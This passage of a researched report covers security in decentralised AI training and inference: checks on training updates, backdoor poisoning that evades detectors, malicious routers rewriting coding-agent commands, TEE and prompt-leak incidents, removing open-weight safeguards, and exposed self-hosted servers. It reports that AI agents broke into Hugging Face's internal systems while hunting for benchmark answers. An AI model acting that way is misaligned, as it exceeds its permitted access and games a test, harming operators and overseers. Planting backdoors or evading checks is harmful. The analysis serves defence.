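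Checking a random sample of updates takes less compute than checking them all, but is less likely to catch an attacker. If the organiser recomputes 5% of the updates, an attacker who sends ten bad ones has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of escaping every check. An attacker who needs only one bad update has a 95% chance of escaping.

### SENTINEL's checks between stages

Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, try to avoid duplicate work in training that divides the model into stages. They place trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the numbers that pass through it:

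new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average of the workers' latest values.

The verifier uses four measures of how far each worker's values are from the moving average, and sets its limits according to how much honest values usually vary. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one. A separate average, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, covers the gradients that travel back through the stages.

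The researchers trained several models under attack. In tests with mixed attacks, they chose the type of false data for each attacker at random:

| Model size and attack | Attackers caught | Banned workers that were attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, mixed attacks | 87–92% | 82–92% |
| 4 billion weights, mixed attacks on forward values | 69% | 95% |
| 1.2 billion weights, out-of-date forward values | 100% | 38% |
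| 1.2 billion weights, noise added to forward values | 0% | None banned |
| 0.6 billion weights, gradients with flipped signs | 0% | None banned |

The missed attacks did fairly little damage. Flipping the signs of gradients raised the smaller model's final error from about 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, while some attacks that SENTINEL caught would have pushed it above 10. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues also proved, under simplified conditions, that attackers who stay within a fixed limit can move the trained model only a limited distance from a good solution.

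That is reassuring about sabotage, but a backdoor is meant to leave ordinary performance unchanged, and the researchers explicitly leave backdoors out of scope. Their results are therefore not evidence that SENTINEL would protect against the attack by Ersoy and colleagues, which barely affected the model's error.

SENTINEL is cheap because verifiers do not repeat the workers' calculations. The researchers estimate that a verifier costs $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. They also estimate that duplicating all the work would catch every attacker but halve the training speed.

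The savings depend on the organiser controlling the verifiers and the first and last stages, running the early part of training with honest workers only, and having an honest majority in every stage. Detection became less accurate when more than about 60% of the attackers acted together.

Requiring an honest majority in every stage is a strict condition. In the main experiments, the researchers made exactly two of the eight workers in each stage malicious. If each worker instead had an independent 25% chance of being malicious, a given stage would lack an honest majority 11% of the time, and at least one of the 14 middle stages would lack one about 82% of the time. More workers per stage would reduce this risk, provided that one person could not register many of them.

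### Proving individual training steps

An auditor can also repeat only part of a training step. In *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), a trainer reports the starting weights, the text and settings used, and the resulting weights. The auditor repeats the step for the model's last layer or last few layers, leaving the rest unchanged. If the auditor's weights for those layers differ too much from the trainer's, the auditor rejects the step.

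This check took as little as a third of the time of a full training step. In three of the four models tested, checking the last layer alone was enough to detect poisoning when about 10% of the examples in a batch were malicious. In the fourth, a Llama model, poisoning became clear only at 50%, but checking a few more layers made the method more sensitive. Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on models with no more than 1.5 billion weights, and the method requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware.

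Ten per cent is also far above the share of poison that Souly and colleagues needed. One poisoned passage in a Covenant-72B batch of 192 would be about 0.5%, and nobody has shown that the auditor could detect a share that small. Like Verde, the method checks whether the trainer used the reported text, not whether that text is safe.

An older approach, proof-of-learning, requires the trainer to save intermediate versions of the model. The auditor then repeats the parts of training where the weights changed most. A backdoor may need only small weight changes, so the auditor could easily repeat the wrong parts. Arun and colleagues add that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such methods.

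A zero-knowledge proof could show that a trainer followed the agreed procedure exactly, without anyone repeating the training. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing such a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself. *VeriLoRA*, a 2026 method for low-rank adaptation cited in *ReplayAudit* (2026), takes 122 to 249 seconds per step. That may be acceptable for a short, valuable job but would be a heavy burden on a run with tens of thousands of steps. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic about large models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a paper cited in *Training Witnesses* (2026).

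### Missing tests on live networks

There appears to be no published test in which an independent attacker tried to plant a backdoor in a live permissionless training run. SENTINEL's most realistic trial used 128 rented cloud machines, but the researchers controlled both the attackers and the defence. Ersoy et al. and Blagoev et al. also ran their attacks on their own test systems.

Many of these researchers work for companies with an interest in open training. Gensyn employees contributed to Verde and both attack studies, Pluralis developed SENTINEL, and the team behind Covenant-72B developed Gauntlet. They deserve credit for publishing attacks and limitations, but an outside team might look for different weaknesses.

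Records from the Covenant-72B run cannot fill the gap. Gauntlet left out some of the updates submitted in each round, but these were not necessarily attacks, because the run had spare peers by design and Gauntlet also rejected updates that were late, faulty or less useful. The run paid contributors, so some may well have tried to cheat for money. The run still produced a good model, which suggests that such cheating did not ruin it. This does not rule out a backdoor, because someone planting one would also have tried to submit useful updates.

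## Running models on machines owned by others

When a trained model runs on a stranger's machine, the machine's owner can cheat by running a cheaper model or changing the answer, much as a contributor to an open training run can cheat. The owner can usually also read the customer's question.

### From the user to the machine

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a script that contains a password, the assistant may send the request through an aggregator, a company that offers many models through one connection. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes one aggregator, OpenRouter, which advertises more than 600 models hosted by over 80 providers. OpenRouter picks a provider by price, speed or other criteria that the customer sets. That provider may forward the request to another company before it reaches a graphics card.

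Encryption protects the request from eavesdroppers on the network, but each company along the way decrypts it before passing it on. Each extra company therefore makes a leak more likely, just as each extra copy of a model's weights does.

| Party | Can read the prompt | Can alter the answer | Can substitute a cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the network | No | No | No |
| Reseller or aggregator | Yes | Yes | Yes, by asking a different model |
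| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of a machine the provider rents | Yes, unless the hardware prevents it | Yes, unless the hardware prevents it | Yes, unless the hardware prevents it |

Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Rašić calls the setting a wish rather than a hard rule. A provider can still read a prompt while processing it, and the customer cannot see whether the provider keeps its promise.

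### Altered answers and substituted models

Altered answers are especially dangerous for coding agents, which may run the commands they receive. For *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, researchers bought access to 28 paid resale services, or routers, from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each in an isolated environment. They found that nine of the 428 routers rewrote the model's commands to run an attacker's code or install an attacker's software. Seventeen free routers used an AWS key that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

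Two of the nine routers hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other interfered only when the agent was running commands without asking permission on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. Both would have passed a short test. The sample came from online shops and public forums, so the 2% rate is weak evidence about established aggregators. But any router can steal credentials without changing an answer, because it handles them in plain text, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. The researchers also found no mechanism in use that cryptographically ties the provider's answer to the one the user receives, according to Coin Insider.

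Model substitution is harder to notice because a weaker model often gives a plausible answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without the official prices or regional restrictions. It identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers. By December 2025, the most popular one had more than 5,900 citations and 58,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

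The researchers compared three of the services with the official versions on usefulness, safety behaviour and model identity, and found that they often behaved differently. For some models, the fingerprints of the answers were consistent with the service running a different model from the one it claimed. This isn't proof, because hidden instructions or different settings can also change a model's behaviour, and three services are too few to show how common the practice is. But a paper that reports results for GPT-5 obtained through such a service may have tested something other than the official model.

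### Repeating and fingerprinting an answer

A user can send the same question to several machines and accept the majority answer. If a fifth of the machines secretly run a cheaper model, a single machine chosen at random has a 20% chance of giving a dishonest answer. With three independent machines, the chance that at least two are dishonest is 10%, and with five machines the chance of a dishonest majority is 6%. The user pays three or five times as much, and three or five owners can read the question.

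Honest operators may also get different outputs from the same model and prompt. Models usually choose words partly at random, and even without that randomness, different graphics cards round numbers differently. A small difference can change one word, and every later word depends on it.

Methods that fingerprint a model's internal values, such as Prime Intellect's TOPLOC, can tolerate small differences. While producing each word, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers. The provider records which are largest and roughly how large they are, and sends this compact record with the answer. A checker runs the promised model on the question and answer together and compares its own record with the provider's. If the provider reports 8.12 at position 41 and the checker gets 8.13, the difference is probably due to rounding. If the checker's largest values are at other positions, the provider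 probably used a different model.

Checking an answer takes much less time than generating it, because the checker already has all the words and can process them at once, while the provider has to produce them one after another. A dishonest provider can exploit this by writing the answer with a cheaper model, then running the promised model over it to get a valid fingerprint. The checker therefore also needs to test whether the promised model would have been likely to choose those words.

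A zero-knowledge proof would be more conclusive. The provider would prove mathematically that a particular model had produced the answer, and checking a proof typically takes far less computing than repeating the work (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Producing the proof, however, takes far more. Arun and colleagues estimated that for training it would take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. If inference had the same overhead, proving one second of it would take nearly three hours of computing.

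### Spot checks and withheld pay

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose auditing only a few jobs but penalising cheating heavily. Their network would withhold each machine owner's pay for a period such as seven days and keep all of it if an audit caught the owner cheating. A public random number would decide whether to audit a job. It would be released only after the owner delivered an answer, so the owner could not cheat only on the unaudited jobs.

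For an owner who cares only about money, cheating does not pay if

p × d × E ≥ g,

where p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit detects cheating, E is the pay at stake and g is the gain from cheating on one job. Suppose a machine does 2,000 jobs a day at one cent each, so that $140 is at stake after seven days. If the owner gains at most one cent by cheating and audits catch 90% of cheats, p must be at least 0.01/(0.9 × 140), or about one job in 12,600. Lin and Zhang double the rate for safety, which comes to 0.32 audits per machine per day. A busier machine has more pay at stake, so it needs the same number of audits per day and a smaller share of its jobs checked.

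New owners have no pay at stake, so the network would always audit their first job and ask for a deposit of about a ninth of one payment. A machine doing 2,000 jobs a day would go through about 21 audits before seven days' pay had built up. An owner who was caught and returned under a new name would have to start again.

The scheme depends heavily on accurate audits. If honest owners will tolerate losing 1% of their income to false accusations, audits can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they check. Neither a longer waiting period nor a larger network raises this limit, because a false accusation also costs more when more pay is at stake.

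These results come from a simplified mathematical model, and its weakest assumption for security is that cheating gains the owner no more than the price of the job. That is roughly true of an owner who cheats to save electricity. But with the doubled audit rate in the example, cheating on one job costs an owner two cents on average, so an owner who could earn more than that by inserting malicious code into an answer would still profit from trying.

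Audits also don't protect confidentiality. The owner of an ordinary machine can read every prompt, and the network must keep a copy of each prompt until the job can no longer be audited. Lin and Zhang would therefore use outside machines only for jobs whose customers had agreed to let strangers read them.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which Google uses to train some Gboard models, are also meant to protect prompts and answers. The processor encrypts the part of memory that a program uses, so other software on the machine cannot read it. Large models also need graphics cards with a similar protected mode, which Nvidia makes. Before sending a prompt, the user's app asks for an attestation, a signed certificate of which code is running:

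1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code it loads.
2. The code creates a pair of keys. It publishes one for encrypting messages and keeps the other, which decrypts them, inside the protected area.
3. The user's app sends a random number.
4. The processor signs a certificate containing the code's fingerprint, the public key and the random number. The chip maker vouches for the signing key.
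5. The app checks the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprint with one computed from the published source code.
6. If everything matches, the app encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the code inside can read it.

If the attested code also checks a fingerprint of the weights, the provider cannot secretly switch to a cheaper model. Attestation can therefore protect integrity as well as confidentiality, with much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof requires.

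Small omissions can undo this protection. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a system that Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without reading them. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the certificates originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the user. Without them, an attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its certificate and keys, then impersonated it indefinitely.

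*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that the audit found 28 problems, eight of them high severity. In one case, the machine loaded settings after taking the fingerprint, and those settings could bring in code that the certificate did not cover. In another, a check relied on the machine's own report of whether it had the latest security fixes. Meta changed the check to use information signed by AMD, the chip maker.

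### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on TEEs. Phala (2025), a company that sells inference in TEEs, explains that the attacker attaches a device to the connection between a running server's processor and its memory. The device records the encrypted traffic, from which the attacker can work out cryptographic keys. An attacker with a key for signing certificates could make an unprotected machine look protected.

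Phala said its customers remained fully protected, partly because the attack requires direct access to the server. That argument is reasonable for a guarded data centre but weak for an open network, where users may need protection from the people who have that access. Someone who keeps their own machine at home, for example, can attach a device to it without breaking in.

Phala also acknowledged that attestation alone does not prove where a machine is. Developers have tried to address this with "Proof of Cloud", in which witnesses vouch that a protected machine belongs to a known cloud operator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the witnesses are needed because the operators' own certificates may not help. For example, Google Cloud's attestation for machines with Intel and AMD chips, the two main kinds of protected machine, had no real endorsement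 from Google. Accepting only machines that such witnesses approve gives users physical security but excludes most of the small owners whom an open network is supposed to include.

### Two million planted secrets

On 19 November 2026, HD Moore of the security company Dragos published evidence that inference providers were leaking prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes planting traceable secrets in about two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web link and credentials such as working AWS keys for an empty account. If anyone used a key, the researchers knew which prompt it came from.

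In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dragos's test ran from July to November and exposed break-ins at three hosting providers. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos had sent during several short periods, which contained about 200 AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

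Some of the stolen prompts had been sent with the zero data retention (ZDR) setting on. Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Rašić blamed broken promises by providers rather than a security breach, but the evidence points to both.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. The Chinese-language account *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) describes a marketplace that gave each request to the lowest bidder. The sellers could read customers' prompts in their logs. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or retention.

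The Chinese AI company MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including requests with the zero data retention (ZDR) setting, and had automatically opened some of those links. It said it had turned this off for the affected routes, deleted the stored links, and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked.

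Moore's method probably understates the problem, because it can't detect a thief who reads a prompt without using the key or opening the link. If several companies handled a leaked prompt, it is also easier to identify the prompt than the company responsible. OpenRouter has since begun tracing where providers forward requests.

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. It removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter had not named the three providers as of 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

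### Phala's server and NEAR AI's missing password

According to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, the three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala's inclusion was surprising because all its inference is supposed to run in TEEs. But Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, a test setting that skips the normal protection. The attackers had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Miller thinks the hardware should have stopped the theft if used properly.

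Phala had suffered a different attack in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to some customers' protected machines. Phala later said the script copied secrets from those machines to the attacker's server. The company says the flaw was in its web interface, which failed to check who was making the change, and did not affect the TEEs or the attestation system.

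NEAR AI, which also sells inference in TEEs, had its protection switched on, but an attacker still got in. The company used SGLang, a widely available program for running models, which has an administrative function for updating a model's weights that can execute incoming data as code. Miller explains that NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect such functions, and that a bug in its own proxy, the program that filters outside requests, let the attacker reach one of them between 6 and 8 November.

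The attacker could then have watched requests on that server, including confidential ones, and moved from it to other systems. NEAR AI (2026) reports that the attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents outside the protected environment. The company found no sign that the attacker accessed stored conversations or files from its chat service. It acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator but not from a flaw in the software running inside the protected environment.

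Attestation would not have warned users about this attack beforehand. The certificate correctly identified the code, and the code was unsafe.

### A key outside Venice's encryption

Venice resells access to models on other companies' protected machines and offers to encrypt messages all the way to those machines. The user's app encrypts the question so that only the protected machine can read it, and sends a public key for the machine to use when encrypting the answer. Miller explains that this public key is sent outside the encrypted message, and that Venice's server rewrites the field containing it on every request.

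An intruder who controls Venice's server could read the protected machine's answers without the user noticing. The intruder would replace the user's key with their own, so the machine would encrypt the answer with the intruder's key. The intruder could then decrypt and read the answer, encrypt it again with the user's key and send it on. A researcher known as KTibow reported this weakness in November and added that Venice or Phala could also expose the user's questions by inserting an instruction to repeat the whole conversation in the answer. KTibow did not report any known theft of messages.

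The failures have quite different causes:

| Case | What failed | State of the hardware protection |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Hardware: a physical device exposed keys | Broken in a research demonstration |
| Phala, June 2026 | Software outside the protected area | Working, but the attacker could change what ran inside |
| Phala, November 2026 | Configuration, after a breach of the dashboard | Bypassed |
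| NEAR AI, November 2026 | Configuration and software | Working, with the attacker inside |
| Venice, November 2026 | Design of the encryption | Working, but the answer could go to the wrong reader |

None of the 2026 cases required an attacker to break the chips' security, so better hardware would not have prevented them. Better hardware does matter for networks that use machines in strangers' homes.

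### What public code and volunteers caught

Phala and NEAR AI publish much of their code, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases from July onwards. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy separated those functions from outside requests. It missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy, both of which the attacker needed.

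An open-source developer, Steve Phillips, had also reported that some of Phala's live traffic passed through software in bypass mode. In both cases, volunteers had published a serious warning before the attack. They could do so because the code was public, but that did not ensure that anyone fixed the problem in time.

Four volunteer reviews between March and November, including one by Miller, failed to find Venice's weakness, although all the reviewers had looked at the relevant code. Four reviews with the same blind spot provide much less protection than four independent ones, and the same applies to holders of a secret who all run the same software.

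The systems of Phala and NEAR AI, and therefore Venice's encrypted service, also share a software package called dstack, so a flaw in it could expose all three. Miller counts one professional audit of dstack, by the firm zkSecurity in 2025, while the unsigned ratings site Own Your Mind also lists one by Code4rena. Miller found no private inference provider with a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, that covered these systems.

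### How decentralised the services are

Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". The inference services combine machines from several owners with central control in different ways:

| Service | Who supplies the machines | What remains central |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Dozens of providers | OpenRouter routes requests and admits or removes providers |
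| Phala | Phala and owners it approves | Approval of new graphics cards, and one program that orders its blockchain's transactions |
| NEAR AI | NEAR AI | The company runs the service and holds the administrative credentials |
| Venice's encrypted service | Other providers | Venice's server handles every request |
| Lin and Zhang's proposed network | Anyone with a suitable graphics card | One operator may at first match jobs, run audits and release pay |

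The description of Phala's controls comes from Own Your Mind and may be out of date. Phala also depended on OpenRouter, which Miller reports supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, until that traffic stopped on 11 November. OpenRouter's central position let it cut off a leaking provider for all its customers at once, but also gave it the power to take away most of another company's business.

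More owners could improve availability, but Lin and Zhang acknowledge that real failures are correlated. Home machines in the same area may share a power supply or internet provider, and many owners may want their computers back at the same time of day.

Large companies are adopting similar hardware. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had published papers on the idea. A large laboratory can keep its machines in guarded buildings, which makes physical attacks much harder, and users can reach it without a reseller. Meta paid for a professional audit of its WhatsApp system, while Phala and NEAR AI depended largely on volunteers to examine how their services used the hardware.

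A company that runs both the model and the app also controls the checks. WhatsApp's app specifies which security fixes a protected machine must have, so its users rely on Meta to choose well and to send everyone the same genuine app. Independent providers let users choose someone else's app, as teemoon's customers do. That separates the party running the model from the one checking the certificate, provided users can find an app developer who checks more carefully than the provider does.

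## Open weights, self-hosting and models split among many holders

People who don't trust any inference provider can run a model on their own machines, but only if they can get the weights. The developers of the strongest models keep their weights secret. Others publish theirs, and a few groups are experimenting with splitting a model among many people.

| | One guarded copy | Open weights | Split weights |
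|---|---|---|---|
| How an outsider gets the model | Breaks into the developer's systems | Downloads it | Collects matching pieces of every part |
| Who can take it away from users | The developer | Nobody, once they have a copy | Anyone who can remove every copy of one piece |
| What it takes to fix a flaw | The developer updates its own servers | Each user installs a new version | The holders change every affected piece |

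### Stealing a guarded copy

At two bytes per weight, a model with 671 billion weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes. A thief inside the developer's network could send it out over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about three hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 12 days, which gives security staff more time to notice. The model's answers are short pieces of text, so a tight limit doesn't have to slow ordinary use. Anthropic described using such limits in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

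*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
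| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to let fewer people access them, whereas decentralised designs do the opposite. In 2024 the researchers thought that reaching the top level of security would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

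Even a secret model rarely exists as a single copy, because the weights must be loaded into the memory of the machines that answer questions. Training across several sites with Decoupled DiLoCo also puts a full copy at each site.

Protecting a model's weights does not stop a competitor from imitating the model by training another one on its answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

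### What users gain from open weights

The clearest gain from self-hosting is confidentiality. If a prompt never leaves the user's machine, attackers cannot steal it from a hosting company. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes such thefts from three providers. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) gives the examples of a trading firm that cannot risk revealing its strategy and a defence contractor that is not allowed to send classified material off its premises.

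The model also stays available to users, because no provider can cut them off or refuse a request. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open models, needed that access in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

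The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The stolen credentials in those records also stayed inside the company.

Outsiders can examine open weights directly, which helps researchers look for flaws but also lets attackers practise without a provider watching their attempts.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it after release. If someone later finds a backdoor, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users who want the dangerous behaviour can keep the old version.

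### Safeguards that users can train away

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a user with the weights can often undo it with a little more training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods intended to make refusals harder to remove and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point, could defeat them.

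Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, at least for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. On unrelated tasks, they performed about as well as models trained on unfiltered data.

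At an estimated six operations per weight per token, that retraining takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about nine hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed. The experiment therefore shows that the safeguard can survive an attack that uses little compute, but not that it would survive a determined one. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so connecting the model to a search engine might bypass the filter.

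The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before publishing the weights in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking probably depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Neither score measures how much it would cost to train the missing ability back in.

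OpenAI took a different approach with its open model gpt-oss by assuming that the safeguards would fail. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. This is a sensible test to run before a release that nobody can reverse. But the result depends on the training methods and tools available in 2025, and attackers can apply later ones to the same weights.

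### Self-hosted servers left open

Running a model at home keeps prompts away from providers, but the owner then has to do the provider's security work, and many do it badly. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that a scan by researchers at Mysterium VPN, published in September, found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, the usual way to check who is connecting to a web service.

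A scan finds only the servers that outsiders can reach. It misses any model that runs safely on a laptop or behind a company's firewall, so the 2% figure does not describe self-hosting in general. Some owners may also have opened their servers on purpose.

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has no built-in authentication. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner who changes this setting to reach the model from another device can open it to everyone. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open Ollama servers in February, including 1,829 in the United States and 1,712 in China. Anyone could use the models on these servers and, in some cases, download weights that the owner had adapted privately.

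LiteLLM is a gateway program that passes requests to several AI providers and stores the owner's keys for them. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 3,074 of these gateways on the internet, and 294 of them accepted a publicly known example key as the admin key. That key gave access to the stored provider keys, and in tests it could also lead to access to the owner's cloud account.

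Criminals are looking for such servers. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, according to Techzine. Attempts began within hours of a server appearing in the results of a public scanning service. One group checked which servers worked, then sold access to services from more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40–60%, while the rightful owners paid the bills.

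A second group looked for servers using the Model Context Protocol, which connects a model to files, databases and other tools. An attacker who breaks into one can get much more than free answers, because the model may have access to the owner's internal systems.

Attackers can also tamper with what users see. The security company Intruder found more than 90 exposed installations, in sectors including government and finance, where an outsider could change a chatbot's instructions or poison its answers. A single wrong setting could therefore compromise the integrity of the system as well as the confidentiality that led a user to choose self-hosting.

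### One engine behind many programs

Self-hosted models run on millions of separately owned machines, but much of their software is the same. Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All rely on llama.cpp, a free program that loads a model's weights and does the calculations. On 7 August 2026, Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera published ten flaws in llama.cpp.

One of the flaws has been demonstrated on an Android phone. When a user leaves a chat screen, an app can release the memory that holds the model's working data while another part of the app is still using it. An attacker who gets other data into that memory at the right moment can make the app run the attacker's instructions, with the same access as the app, including to its private files.

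Two more flaws affect llama.cpp's own server program, which can unload a model to save memory after a period without requests. The server could do this while still working on a request. Tokarev and Itach report that VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software flaws, lists both with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. They could not complete the usual disclosure process with the project's maintainers, and five of the ten flaws, including these two, were still unpatched when they checked on 1 June. They published their own patches for those five.

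Some of the flaws affect only certain programs built on llama.cpp. The Android flaw is in sample code that app developers copied, and the two server flaws matter only to people who turned on automatic unloading. Flaws in the code that reads model files could affect more of these programs, because they all use the same file format. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), published in May, describes several flaws that an attacker could trigger with a specially made model file, which a user might download thinking it was an ordinary model.

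A central provider can patch its servers the day a fix appears. A fix for local software has to pass from llama.cpp to each program that includes it and then to each user, and some users never update. Open weights protect users from the failure of any one provider, but a flaw in shared software that few of them have examined can still affect many of them at once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

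Users of open models also depend on the sites they download from. If Hugging Face went offline, people who already had a model could keep using it. If an intruder replaced a model's files on the site, anyone who downloaded them afterwards could receive an altered model.

In July 2026 an intruder did get into Hugging Face's internal systems. The attack took place over a weekend:

1. The intruder supplied a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the way Hugging Face processed datasets and ran code on one of its machines.
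2. From there, the intruder gained control of the underlying computer.
3. The intruder collected credentials for cloud services and computer clusters.
4. With those credentials, the intruder moved into several internal clusters.

Hugging Face attributed the attack to a system of AI agents but said on 16 July that it did not know which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were involved, according to Fortune (2026). The models had been looking for the answers to a benchmark. This attack involved models from a company that guards its strongest ones, whereas much of the debate about open weights concerns attackers who remove a public model's safeguards.

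The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets, and no problems when it checked the software it publishes.

That is good evidence that no altered model went out, but it does not show that the intruder was unable to make changes. Dubach makes this distinction in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and notes that some of the company's findings cover only the machines and records it examined.

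Users can check for altered files by comparing a download's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. They need to get the published fingerprint from somewhere other than the download site, because an intruder who can replace the model there may be able to replace the fingerprint too.

The attack also makes RAND's security levels harder to apply, because they classify attackers by their people, time and money. Hugging Face recorded thousands of actions by software over a few days, so a small group with capable AI agents may now be able to do work that once needed a large team.

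### Who held all of Pluralis-8B

Splitting the weights is meant to let many parties take part while keeping the full model secret. In Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B, each machine holds only one stage of the model. The programs that send text through the stages have access to the whole route but hold no weights. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights".

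This was true of the outside contributors, who could join only the five middle stages. Even a group of contributors with all five would lack the first and last stages, which contain the parts that turn text into numbers and numbers back into words.

But the statement was not true of Pluralis, the company running the system. It ran all of the first and last stages, and its machines did the averaging for the middle ones. Pluralis also regularly saved copies of the stages, called checkpoints, in cloud storage so new contributors could download them. It therefore had everything it needed to assemble the full model, even if no single machine ever did.

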